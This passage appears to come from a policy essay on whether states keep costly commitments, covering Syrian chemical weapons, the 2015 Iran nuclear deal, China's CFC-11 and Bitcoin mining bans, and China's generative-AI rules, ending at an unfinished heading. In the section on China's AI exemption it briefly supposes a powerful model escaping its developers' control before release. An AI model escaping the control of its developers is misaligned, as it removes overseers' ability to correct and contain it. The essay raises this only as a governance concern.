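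Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government under Ahmed al-Sharaa opened sites and archives to the OPCW. Besides the 26 locations Syria had declared, the OPCW now has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme. By late May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations and judged that Syria should perhaps have declared at least four. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents or traces of them.

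That month a team working in the north and centre of the country found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the find confirmed his staff's reports since 2014 that Assad's government had withheld information and tried to mislead them (Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*).

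In August 2026 inspectors watched the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under OPCW supervision since 2014. By then the government had also declared another production facility, two storage facilities and a newly discovered ingredient for nerve agents, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). The OPCW had restored Syria's voting rights in July. In early November its inspectors identified what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, Syria's state news agency reported in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

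These finds prove deliberate concealment but do not yet show how much Assad kept. The 42 bombs were empty, and they are a small find compared with the 1,300 tonnes he gave up. The full amount may never be known, because Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites after Assad fell and 75 undeclared cylinders have disappeared from a location near Aleppo. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine, *Arms Control Today*, that he does not expect a completely accurate declaration.

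The change in Syria's behaviour is strong evidence for the priority claim. Syria's leadership changed in December 2024, but its treaty obligations stayed the same and it did not acquire powerful independent courts in the months that followed. The new rulers had good reason to cooperate, since the weapons incriminated their enemies and openness helped them win foreign recognition. The test would be harder if inspectors wanted to see a weapon that the new government had built for itself.

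Inspection had mixed results. Outsiders correctly concluded within a year or two that the declaration was false, but they could not find the hidden bombs for another decade, until a government that wanted them found was in power.

### The limits in the 2015 nuclear deal

Iran's enrichment plants were easier to watch. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Fast-spinning machines called centrifuges raise that share to between 3% and 5% for most power stations, or to about 90% for a bomb. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit enrichment in return for relief from many economic sanctions. The aim was to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal.

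| Subject | Limit | When Iran first broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% for 15 years | July 2019 |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg, as uranium hexafluoride, for 15 years | July 2019 |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium at the Natanz plant | 5,060 of the oldest type for 10 years | September 2019, by using newer types |
| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | No enrichment for 15 years | November 2019 |
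| Extra inspection | Access to undeclared sites; monitoring of centrifuge production for 20 years and of uranium ore for 25 | February 2021 |

These limits were burdensome. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, removed roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges and disabled the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium, the other material used in nuclear bombs.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, installed cameras and electronic seals and could visit the enrichment plants daily. The deal also set a procedure for settling disputes within 24 days if Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious site. From January 2016 the agency reported every quarter that Iran was within its enrichment limits. The exceptions in those years were minor. Twice in 2016, for example, Iran held slightly more than the permitted 130 tonnes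 of heavy water, which some reactors use, and sent the surplus abroad.

### The American withdrawal and Iran's response

President Donald Trump's administration twice certified to Congress in 2017 that Iran was complying. In October it declined to certify the deal because it considered the sanctions relief out of proportion to what Iran had given up. On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and would restore its sanctions. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad.

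American law allowed the president to leave the deal. It was a political commitment that the Senate had never approved as a treaty, and he could restore sanctions under existing statutes. The exit was less clearly lawful under international law. The deal had no withdrawal clause, the United States did not take a complaint through the deal's dispute procedure, and lawyers disagree about whether the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal obliged members to carry it out. The United States left openly, as Japan had in 1934, but Japan had followed a procedure in its treaty.

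Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under their 1955 friendship treaty. In October 2018 the court ordered the United States to let Iran buy medicine, food and parts for aircraft safety. The United States announced the same day that it would end the treaty.

Iran stayed within the enrichment limits for another year while European governments tried to preserve some of its trade, but they largely failed because their companies feared American penalties. In May 2019 Iran announced that it would reduce its compliance in steps, and generally told the other parties before each one. It cited a paragraph of the deal recording its position that restored sanctions would entitle it to stop complying "in whole or in part". The Europeans rejected this justification for the breaches and began the dispute procedure in January 2020.

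Domestic law also mattered, but it pushed Iran away from compliance. After assassins killed a leading nuclear scientist in November 2020, the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20% and an end to the extra inspections unless sanctions eased. President Hassan Rouhani's government opposed the law but carried it out. Parliament could overrule the elected president, but not the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By April 2021 Iran was enriching to 60%, a level no other country without nuclear weapons had reached.

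### The dispute over Iran's earlier work

The inspectors also had an older inquiry into whether Iran had once tried to design a bomb, which Iran has always denied. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 to do work relevant to a nuclear explosive. Some of the work continued afterwards, but the agency found no credible sign of any after 2009, and it judged that the effort had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some technical skills. Its board then closed the inquiry so that the deal could begin.

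Israeli agents reopened the matter in January 2018 by stealing a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. Inspectors later found particles of processed uranium at undeclared sites connected with the old programme. In June 2025 the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, told its board that Iran had not given technically credible explanations, as UN News (2025) reported. By then the agency had concluded that three of the sites had been part of a structured, secret nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

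Opponents of the deal say the archive proves that Iran negotiated in bad faith and kept its bomb designs for later. Supporters answer that the work was old and Iran's dishonesty about it made inspection more necessary. Neither side's evidence shows that Iran secretly exceeded the enrichment limits between 2016 and 2018. But Iran's duty to declare nuclear material comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it ratified in 1970, so by hiding such material, Iran broke an older, legally binding promise. The particles also show that nuclear work can leave evidence for decades.

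American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003, mainly in response to international pressure. If they were right, foreign pressure changed what Iran's leaders did even in a secret programme.

### Iran after the strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligation to account for nuclear material. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attack nine days later.

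Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% just before the strikes, according to an IAEA estimate quoted in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's usual measure. Inspectors have not verified the stock since.

In September 2025 Iran agreed in Cairo to a process for resuming inspections, and later that month the European parties to the 2015 deal brought back the earlier UN sanctions. When the IAEA's board passed a resolution in November urging Iran to account for its uranium, Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of American-Iranian talks in Geneva. By June negotiators were focusing on a preliminary deal that would leave the nuclear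 issues for later (Al-Monitor, 2026).

In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. In the previous quarter it had inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Iran blamed security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*).

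The Non-Proliferation Treaty still requires Iran to admit inspectors, even though the 2015 deal has lapsed, and the International Atomic Energy Agency maintains that the attacks do not excuse the delay. But the bombing may have made disclosure look dangerous to Iranian officials, because the location of any surviving plant they reveal might reach an enemy air force.

### Why the two records differ

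Assad wanted above all to stay in power, and chemical weapons helped him do it. He gave up his declared arsenal when keeping it seemed likely to bring American bombing, but he hid other weapons and used gas again once that danger had receded. Iran's leaders wanted relief from sanctions, and many probably also wanted to stay close to being able to build a bomb. The nuclear deal gave them much of the relief they wanted in exchange for moving further from being able to build one.

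The main penalty Iran faced for a violation was losing sanctions relief. Once the United States had restored its sanctions anyway, Iran had much less to lose by exceeding the limits. This change in what other states offered can explain why Iran breached them. The inspectors could see the enrichment plants as well in July 2019 as they could a year earlier, so a lower chance of detection cannot explain the breaches.

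The two cases do not show what either government would have done without inspectors, because inspection came with the threat of force in Syria and with sanctions relief in Iran. The other powers probably would not have lifted sanctions in return for Iran's promises alone, though, so inspection probably made that deal possible even though it could not make it last. Inspection also depended on the consent of the inspected state. Iran ended the extra checks in 2021 and most of the rest in 2025, and an AI agreement that relied on visits to data centres could fail in the same way.

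The United States, the state with strong courts, was the first to stop performing its side of the Iran deal, which is the opposite of what Dodge and Hochberg would predict. Inspectors were reporting at the time that Iran had kept to the enrichment limits. The advocates can fairly reply that the United States left openly and within its own law, while Iran had concealed nuclear material for years. That difference matters to a partner who fears being deceived, but it would have been little comfort to an Iranian official who had argued for shipping the uranium to Russia.

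## China's bans on CFC-11 and Bitcoin mining

China has banned Bitcoin mining and the production of CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone. Both are profitable, and outsiders can measure them without the government's help. Companies kept doing both, and hid it from Beijing as well as from foreigners. An AI limit could fail in the same way even if China's leaders meant to keep it.

### How air stations detected new CFC-11

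Manufacturers once used CFC-11 as a refrigerant and to make insulating foam. High in the atmosphere it releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments, rich countries agreed to stop making such gases by the mid-1990s and developing countries by 2010. China joined in 1991. Yang (2024) explains in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* that China received money for the phase-out from a fund that industrialised countries pay into, and that it had a strong record of compliance until 2018.

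Governments report their own CFC-11 production, and by 2010 they reported none. Old foam and cooling equipment still leaked the gas, but the leaks should have shrunk over time. Two scientific networks, one run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), were checking this with instruments at 13 remote sites around the world, according to NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021).

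Scientists can estimate global CFC-11 emissions from how fast the gas's atmospheric concentration falls. CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere for about 50 years on average, so without emissions its concentration would fall by about 2% a year. Between mid-2015 and mid-2017 it fell by only 0.4% a year, so emissions must have been replacing the other 1.6%. The scientists' full models also account for changes in the winds and in how fast the gas breaks down.

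In May 2018 a team led by NOAA's Stephen Montzka reported that annual CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2013, give or take 5,000. The team suspected secret production, probably in East Asia.

A year later, a paper in *Nature* by Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source. They used measurements from stations at Gosan, South Korea, and Hateruma, Japan. When wind from an industrial area reaches such a station, the concentration of CFC-11 jumps above its usual level. The team traced where that air had been, then worked out which pattern of emissions would best reproduce the readings. They estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with a standard deviation of 3,000 tonnes.

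Most of the increase in China's CFC-11 emissions came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China's increase made up at least 40–60% of the global rise. Nobody could locate the source of the rest because much of the world is out of range of any suitable monitoring station.

Leaks from old products were an unlikely explanation. NOAA notes that eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, followed a similar path, as did its emissions of CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside CFC-11.

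### Why foam makers broke the ban

In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were making insulating foam with CFC-11. One company representative told its investigators that the legal substitute, HCFC-141b, cost about 1,000 yuan ($150) a tonne more and did not work as well, according to Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"*. The group thought regulation had raised the price of HCFC-141b. China had tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012, and in 2013 it began to phase out HCFC-141b, which also damages ozone, making it more profitable to break the ban on CFC-11.

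Breaking the ban on CFC-11 carried little risk. Fines ranged from 5,000 to 1 million yuan. One factory kept a stock of the legal chemical "just for show" during inspections. A representative of another said local environmental officers called to tell him to shut down before the city's inspectors came. Illegal CFC-11 producers moved often, and their customers were reluctant to say where they were.

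Executives also told the investigators that most of the industry used CFC-11, but this is hearsay. The group estimated the resulting emissions at 10,000 to 12,000 tonnes a year. This was close to Montzka's figure, but the group already knew that figure and was trying to explain it.

### Denial and enforcement

At a treaty meeting in Vienna that month, China's delegation denounced the group's report as "baseless accusations". Other governments had some leverage through the treaty's fund. Japan said it might find it hard to keep paying as much into the fund if countries receiving the money were still producing the gas. By November, Yang writes, China had acknowledged that its monitoring system was "extremely weak" and had begun a national enforcement campaign.

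The Chinese government described the campaign in *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the UN Environment Programme circulated to the treaty's members. Officials inspected 1,172 companies between August and October 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan for using CFC-11. The average fine was about 233,000 yuan, which a company could have saved by using about 233 tonnes of CFC-11 if the substitute really cost 1,000 yuan a tonne more.

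The environment ministry also demolished a CFC-11 plant behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning and another in a disused factory building in Henan. Some of the suspects faced criminal proceedings. The government could punish factory owners under Chinese law once it wanted to.

Some denials continued after Rigby's paper appeared in May 2019. Hou (2019) reports in *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used* that a centre under the environment ministry said it was "impossible" that China was using much CFC-11. The centre relied on an industry association's finding that purchases of legal foaming agents matched the amount of foam produced, but these records conflicted with the air measurements. The same month, officials destroyed a third illegal plant, also in Henan.

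The three plants together held 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11, only about two days' worth of the extra emissions from eastern China. Controlling the raw material, carbon tetrachloride, probably did more good. From June 2019 the ministry stationed inspectors, in two-week shifts, at all 16 plants that produced it as a by-product, and required automatic meters on their output. Watching 16 chemical plants is much easier than watching over a thousand foam companies. Some proposals for monitoring AI computing also focus on a scarce input, advanced chips.

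### The fall in emissions

Two studies in *Nature* in February 2021 found that emissions had dropped again. The figures are in thousands of tonnes a year.

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (to 2018 for the world) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China accounted for 60% of the global fall in CFC-11 emissions, plus or minus 30 percentage points. Foam makers there had also put an estimated 75,000 tonnes of newly made CFC-11 into their products, which will leak it slowly. Even so, the scientists thought the world had avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, described the episode as the first known substantive violation of the Montreal Protocol, and Montzka said the treaty appeared to have passed the test.

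Exposure may not have been the only reason illegal production fell. Data on the related chemicals suggest that production declined during 2017 and 2018, and Montzka's team did not publish until May 2018. Some producers may have stopped before then for another reason, possibly the central government's pollution inspections of 2016 and 2017. But global emissions did not fall sharply until 2019, after the enforcement campaign had begun.

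Some evidence also suggests that China still has trouble controlling its chemical industry. The two studies in *Nature* covered CFC-11 only up to early 2020. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region emitted 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year, well after the treaty had ended most uses that release it into the air. Factories are still allowed to use it as a raw material for other products, so these emissions do not show that anyone was making CFC-11 again. Yang adds that rising levels of two other controlled gases led to new suspicions about China in 2023 and 2024.

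### Bitcoin mining as a test of limits on computing

Bitcoin miners run machines that guess at a numerical puzzle trillions of times a second. The first miner to find an answer adds the next batch of transactions to a public ledger and earns new bitcoins. A large mine, like an AI data centre, is a building full of specialised chips that uses a lot of electricity. A government that wanted to limit AI computing would also have to control chips, power and buildings.

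Bitcoin mining is easier to hide than the training of a large AI model, because mining machines can run in many separate places, while the chips used for training usually need fast connections to each other. Mining chips are also useless for training AI, so a government can ban mining without setting back its own AI development.

China had the world's largest Bitcoin mining industry when a financial stability committee under its cabinet announced a crackdown in May 2021. In September the authorities declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal and told the provinces to phase out mining. The government said it wanted to protect financial stability and save energy, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*.

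Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China had about three-quarters of the world's Bitcoin mining power in September 2019, 44% in May 2021, and none in July and August 2021. They estimated that its share was back up to 21% by December, second only to that of the United States (Morris 2022, *Despite ban, Bitcoin mining continues in China*).

The initial shutdown was large. The Bitcoin network's total computing power, which can be estimated from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, fell by about half between May and early July 2021. But the estimate of zero cannot have been right, because Cambridge's figure for China jumped to 22% in September, and miners could hardly have rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought that many miners had kept working and disguised their location.

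#### Weaknesses of the location data

Cambridge estimated where miners were from the data of mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and share the rewards. A pool can see the internet address from which each miner connects. A miner who connects through a server abroad appears to be abroad, and Cambridge warned that its figures for Germany and Ireland were probably too high for this reason. The pools that shared their data handled only a minority of the world's mining. Cambridge had to assume that miners in the other pools were spread across countries in a similar way, although several of the pools in its sample were Chinese in origin.

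More recently, Hashrate Index, an industry data service, estimated China's share at 14% at the end of October 2025. The United States had about 38% and Russia 16%, according to Coinspeaker's *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. Cambridge's data suggest that much of the industry never left China, although news reports called this a comeback from zero. The difference between 21% and 14% doesn't show a decline, because the two figures come from different sources and methods.

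Sales of mining machines provide evidence about mining in China that does not depend on internet addresses. Canaan, which makes the machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. That share could also have risen because sales elsewhere were weak, and some buyers may have sent their machines abroad. But such a large increase is hard to explain unless miners in China were buying new equipment.

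Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) attributes the growth in mining to cheap electricity and surplus data-centre space in provinces such as Xinjiang. A local government with unsold electricity and empty buildings has a reason to ignore the ban when miners will pay for both, although there is little direct evidence of officials protecting miners.

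### Why local officials let polluters continue

Air pollution provides much better evidence about local enforcement. Beijing sets the standards and leaves most of the enforcement to provinces and cities. *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* (Shen, Wang and Zhang, 2023) describes how this worked before reforms in the late 2010s. A city's environmental bureau answered to the provincial bureau above it, but the city government controlled the bureau's money and staff, so city leaders could tell it to go easy on an important factory. They had reason to do so because they depended on local companies for revenue and their superiors judged them partly on economic growth. Some bureaus kept part of the pollution charges they collected, so they gained from continued pollution.

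When a problem becomes urgent, the central government often orders a short burst of inspections and punishments, known as campaign-style enforcement. Shen and colleagues link the popularity of campaigns in China to the country's top-down politics and lack of the rule of law. If residents and courts cannot reliably make a local bureau do its job, the pressure has to come from above, and it may end when the inspectors leave. *Reflections on China's campaign-style environmental governance and the way forward* observes that the public often blames local officials for closing a polluting site even when they were following orders.

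Karplus and Wu (2021), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, found that when the environment ministry sent inspectors to a city for a month, concentrations of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and lung disease, fell by 25–27% at coal power stations during the visit. They returned to their old level within about two months of the inspectors' departure. The same researchers later estimated that concentrations fell by 25–52%, and that somewhat more than half of this reduction was reversed afterwards.

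The power stations had chosen measures that were easy to reverse. They switched on scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, or generated less electricity for a few weeks. Inspectors also invited residents to complain about polluters, but the complaints did not single out the dirtiest plants, and plants that received complaints returned to their old pollution levels faster than others.

### Sulphur readings from chimneys and from space

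A government that relies on companies' own reports may not know whether a campaign has worked. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared readings from monitors in power-station chimneys with satellite measurements, which the companies could not alter.

China tightened its sulphur limits for existing coal power stations in July 2014. The maximum fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre of smoke in most areas, and to 50 in "key regions", which were crowded and badly polluted. The researchers had chimney data from 256 power stations in four provinces, starting in November 2013. Because a satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide over an area, they compared satellite and chimney data only for 35 relatively isolated power stations, each with at least half the generating capacity within 35 kilometres.

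| Area | New limit (mg per cubic metre) | Change in chimney readings | Change seen by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 | −28% | −19% |
| Key regions | 50 | −40% | about 0 |

The percentages are converted from the study's logarithmic estimates. The satellite also picks up sulphur from other sources, so the two measures need not match exactly. Both showed a clear fall where the limit was moderate, but in the key regions the chimney monitors recorded an even larger fall and the satellite recorded none.

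The key-region sample was small, and the satellite result is compatible with anything from a 17% fall to a 22% rise. But if the two measures had been related there as they were elsewhere, the satellite should have shown a fall of nearly 30%, well outside that range.

Karplus and colleagues found no sign that rising pollution from neighbouring factories had masked an improvement. They suspect that managers falsified or left out readings. In the key regions, power stations reported much better compliance after gaps of a few weeks in their data, and the penalty for false data had historically been lower than for exceeding the limit. A less dishonest explanation is that companies moved production to boilers without monitors. In either case, the official data were least reliable where the rule was hardest to meet. Nearly half of the power stations in the key regions still reported in June 2016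 that they had not met the new standard, so not all of them hid the problem.

### Campaigns that keep coming back

Violations do not always return after a campaign ends. Shen and colleagues studied industrial companies between 2014 and 2018 and found that, before the central inspections began, the companies that contributed most to a city's output violated pollution standards most often. After the inspections that pattern disappeared, even between visits. The researchers believe the threat outlasted the campaign because companies and officials expected the inspectors to return. *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) also found that the first round of inspections had lasting effects on sulphur dioxide and coarse dust.

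These results are encouraging, but Shen and colleagues assume that the ministry has nearly complete information about the emissions of monitored companies. The satellite comparison gives reason to doubt this assumption. Repeated inspections may have led powerful companies to pollute less, or to report their pollution more carefully.

### Leaders' choices and weak control

Nothing in the CFC-11 record suggests that China's leaders wanted the illegal production. It brought the country little money compared with the embarrassment it caused, and the state put considerable effort into stopping it. The violation happened because Beijing failed to control small companies and the local officials who warned them. Beijing was also responsible for the conditions that made the violation easy, including low fines and the lack of a national network for measuring these gases in the air. China planned to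 start building monitoring stations only in 2021, more than ten years after the ban took effect. Beijing also denied the problem at first.

The sulphur record is more mixed. Karplus and Wu found that power stations owned by the central government went back to polluting sooner than those owned by local governments. Managers of the centrally owned stations outranked the city officials left in charge after the inspectors had gone. They conclude that the central government may have been "unable or unwilling" to keep up the pressure. For its own companies, unwilling seems more likely, since it appoints their heads and could have disciplined them. Perhaps it was unwilling because it also wanted cheap and plentiful electricity.

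China's leadership clearly chose to ban Bitcoin mining, and it has kept the ban on the books even though the United States took over the leading position that China gave up. A costly restriction therefore survived competition without any court to protect it. This supports the priority claim. It is only weak evidence against the competition claim, because the leadership saw Bitcoin as a financial danger and did not want to lead in mining, whereas it does want to lead in AI.

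It is unclear whether Beijing tolerates the remaining mines. Mines use a lot of electricity around the clock, which state-owned grid companies ought to notice, and evidence of continued mining has been public since 2022. In the CFC-11 case, the ministry began raiding factories within months of the first scientific report. The slower response to mining suggests that the leadership cares less about it than about CFC-11, but some miners may go unnoticed because they have their own power supply or pass as ordinary data centres.

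Companies also cheat in states with strong courts. Independent researchers who measured exhaust on the road helped expose Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that it had fitted diesel cars with software to deceive American emissions tests. American prosecutors and car owners then took the company to court, and it paid billions of dollars. People living near a Chinese power station had much less chance of forcing the station or the responsible ministry to act.

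## China's rules for civilian AI

In April 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, proposed strict rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video). Three months later the government published a much weaker final version. It had good reason to worry about competition. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the release of ChatGPT the next month had shown that Chinese companies were behind.

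### The draft and the final text

The draft would have required companies to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China’s AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), this was effectively impossible. Developers train large models on enormous amounts of internet text, and nobody can check all of it.

Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, compared the two versions, and an English translation of the final one is available in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), part of a database of AI laws. The main changes were these:

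| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside companies and universities | Unclear whether the rules applied | Exempt |
| Training data | Guarantee its truth and accuracy | Take "effective measures" to improve them |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, correct the model and report it, with no deadline |
| Security assessment before release | All public services | Only services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
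| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None of its own |

The final text dropped the fines, but it refers regulators to the penalties in other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, so violators can still be punished. It also added a requirement that users, as well as providers, avoid forbidden content, and it let the regulator have foreign services blocked if they broke Chinese rules.

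The exemption covers companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a very powerful model and use it internally without filing anything under these measures. The exemption does little to weaken censorship, since censors care about what the public reads. But a model that could help someone build a weapon, or that might escape its developers' control, could be dangerous before its release, when the measures do not apply.

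### Why the government softened the draft

Companies and scholars objected to the draft. Baidu, which had released a limited version of its Ernie Bot chatbot the month before, lobbied quietly for changes, and Chinese academics held roundtables and published proposed amendments. According to Sun and Zeng, comments from Xiaomi, SenseTime and research institutes linked to the industry ministry, among others, seem to have influenced the final text.

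A weak economy made the government more willing to listen. Growth had dropped to about 3% in 2022, and youth unemployment passed 21% in June 2023. The economic planning agency was the second of seven signatories to the final measures, after the internet regulator. In Chinese government, the order of signatures partly reflects each agency's influence. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, summed up the new mood by writing that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

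Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) linked the changes to China's need to compete for global leadership in AI. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, quotes Zhang Linghan's remark with approval. She writes that a crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had wiped more than $1 trillion off their market value, and she interprets the final measures as a signal to investors that supporters of AI development within the government had prevailed over those who wanted tight control.

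The removal of the accuracy guarantee is weak evidence that competition explains the changes, because a government may drop a rule that nobody can obey even if it has no rivals. The removal of the ban on profiling users is better evidence, because companies could have complied with the ban at some cost. The duty to uphold "core socialist values" had led to a joke in Chinese technology circles that machines must learn how not to speak as well as how to speak. Although the government relaxed duties that slowed the industry, it kept this one, which protected the party.

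China also broke no commitment by softening the draft, because it had never been in force. Governments with strong courts revise their AI rules under similar pressure. In November 2025, for example, the European Commission proposed postponing some of the main duties in the EU's AI Act, partly to help European companies compete.

### Approval before release

Before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, a company must assess the chatbot's security and file it with the regulator through the provincial office. Zhang describes this as a licensing requirement, and wrote in 2024 that no other country had one.

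Under a technical standard from February 2024, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid every delicate subject. Much of the test concerns politics, but it also covers discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing.

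The regulator accepted 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator has accepted an average of about 43 a month since the end of 2024, compared with about 20 a month during 2024. Another 955 products had completed a simpler local registration, which is open to products that run on a model already on file.

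The Carnegie Endowment sees the faster pace as a sign that the government is confident it can control what models write. It reports that specialised teams from the regulator audited companies, focusing strongly on politically sensitive questions. But the pace may also have increased because more companies applied, and the totals do not show how many failed or how long they waited.

### Labels, larger fines and the missing AI law

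Since September 2025, companies have had to give AI-generated text, images, audio and video a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and flag material that looks AI-generated even if the label is missing. Ge Chen, a media law scholar at Durham University, describes these duties in his chapter of a survey by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) and points out that the duties may also burden anonymous and artistic expression.

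Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and raised the maximum fine for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). Generative AI companies can face these fines because the 2023 measures rely on that law for penalties. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethics rules and risk monitoring. The article gives developers no specific safety duty.

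China has been slower to write a general AI law. The cabinet's legislative plan for 2023 listed a draft, according to *China*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The government then delayed it and kept regulating one kind of product at a time. Chen wrote in October 2025 that China still had no stand-alone AI law. In November 2026 the regulator was still approving services under the "interim" measures of 2023.

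The newest of these narrower rules covers AI companions. In April 2026, five agencies issued measures for services that imitate a human personality and offer lasting emotional contact. According to a commentary from the University of Cologne, they are the first national rules of their kind and treat emotional dependence as a distinct risk.

### What the 2026 campaign punished

The regulator enforces many of these rules through campaigns, as Chinese officials have long done with pollution. A campaign that began in April 2026 targeted AI products in two phases. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) gives the totals for the first phase, and Science and Technology Daily's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) gives those for the second.

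| Action | First phase, to early July | Second phase, to early September |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or harmful items removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.6 million |
| Accounts punished | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| Websites, apps and other products punished | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |

The first phase covered how companies ran their products. Officials looked for unfiled models, weak content filters, missing labels and attempts to corrupt training data. They also removed nine open-source datasets. Huawei began checking for filings and labels before admitting AI products to its app store, which makes the rules harder for small developers to ignore.

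In the second phase, officials targeted what people made with AI. The published cases include fake disaster footage, celebrities' faces in vulgar videos, disturbing cartoons aimed at children, and software that ran large numbers of fake accounts. Some accounts had used AI to rewrite classic novels such as *Journey to the West* with absurd plots.

These reports suggest that the regulator focuses its enforcement on filing, filtering, labelling and harmful content. Few of the published cases are openly political, perhaps because the pre-release test has already removed most political answers, or because officials do not want to publicise the rest. The closest the reports come to a concern about dangerous capabilities is a line praising the developer MiniMax for blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software.

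The totals come from the regulator and measure its activity, not how many companies comply. Neither report gives the size of any fine. Both mention large companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek only as helpful participants, while partly hiding the names of the apps they criticise. Either the large companies obey the rules better or the regulator prefers to correct them in private.

### Zhang's case that development comes first

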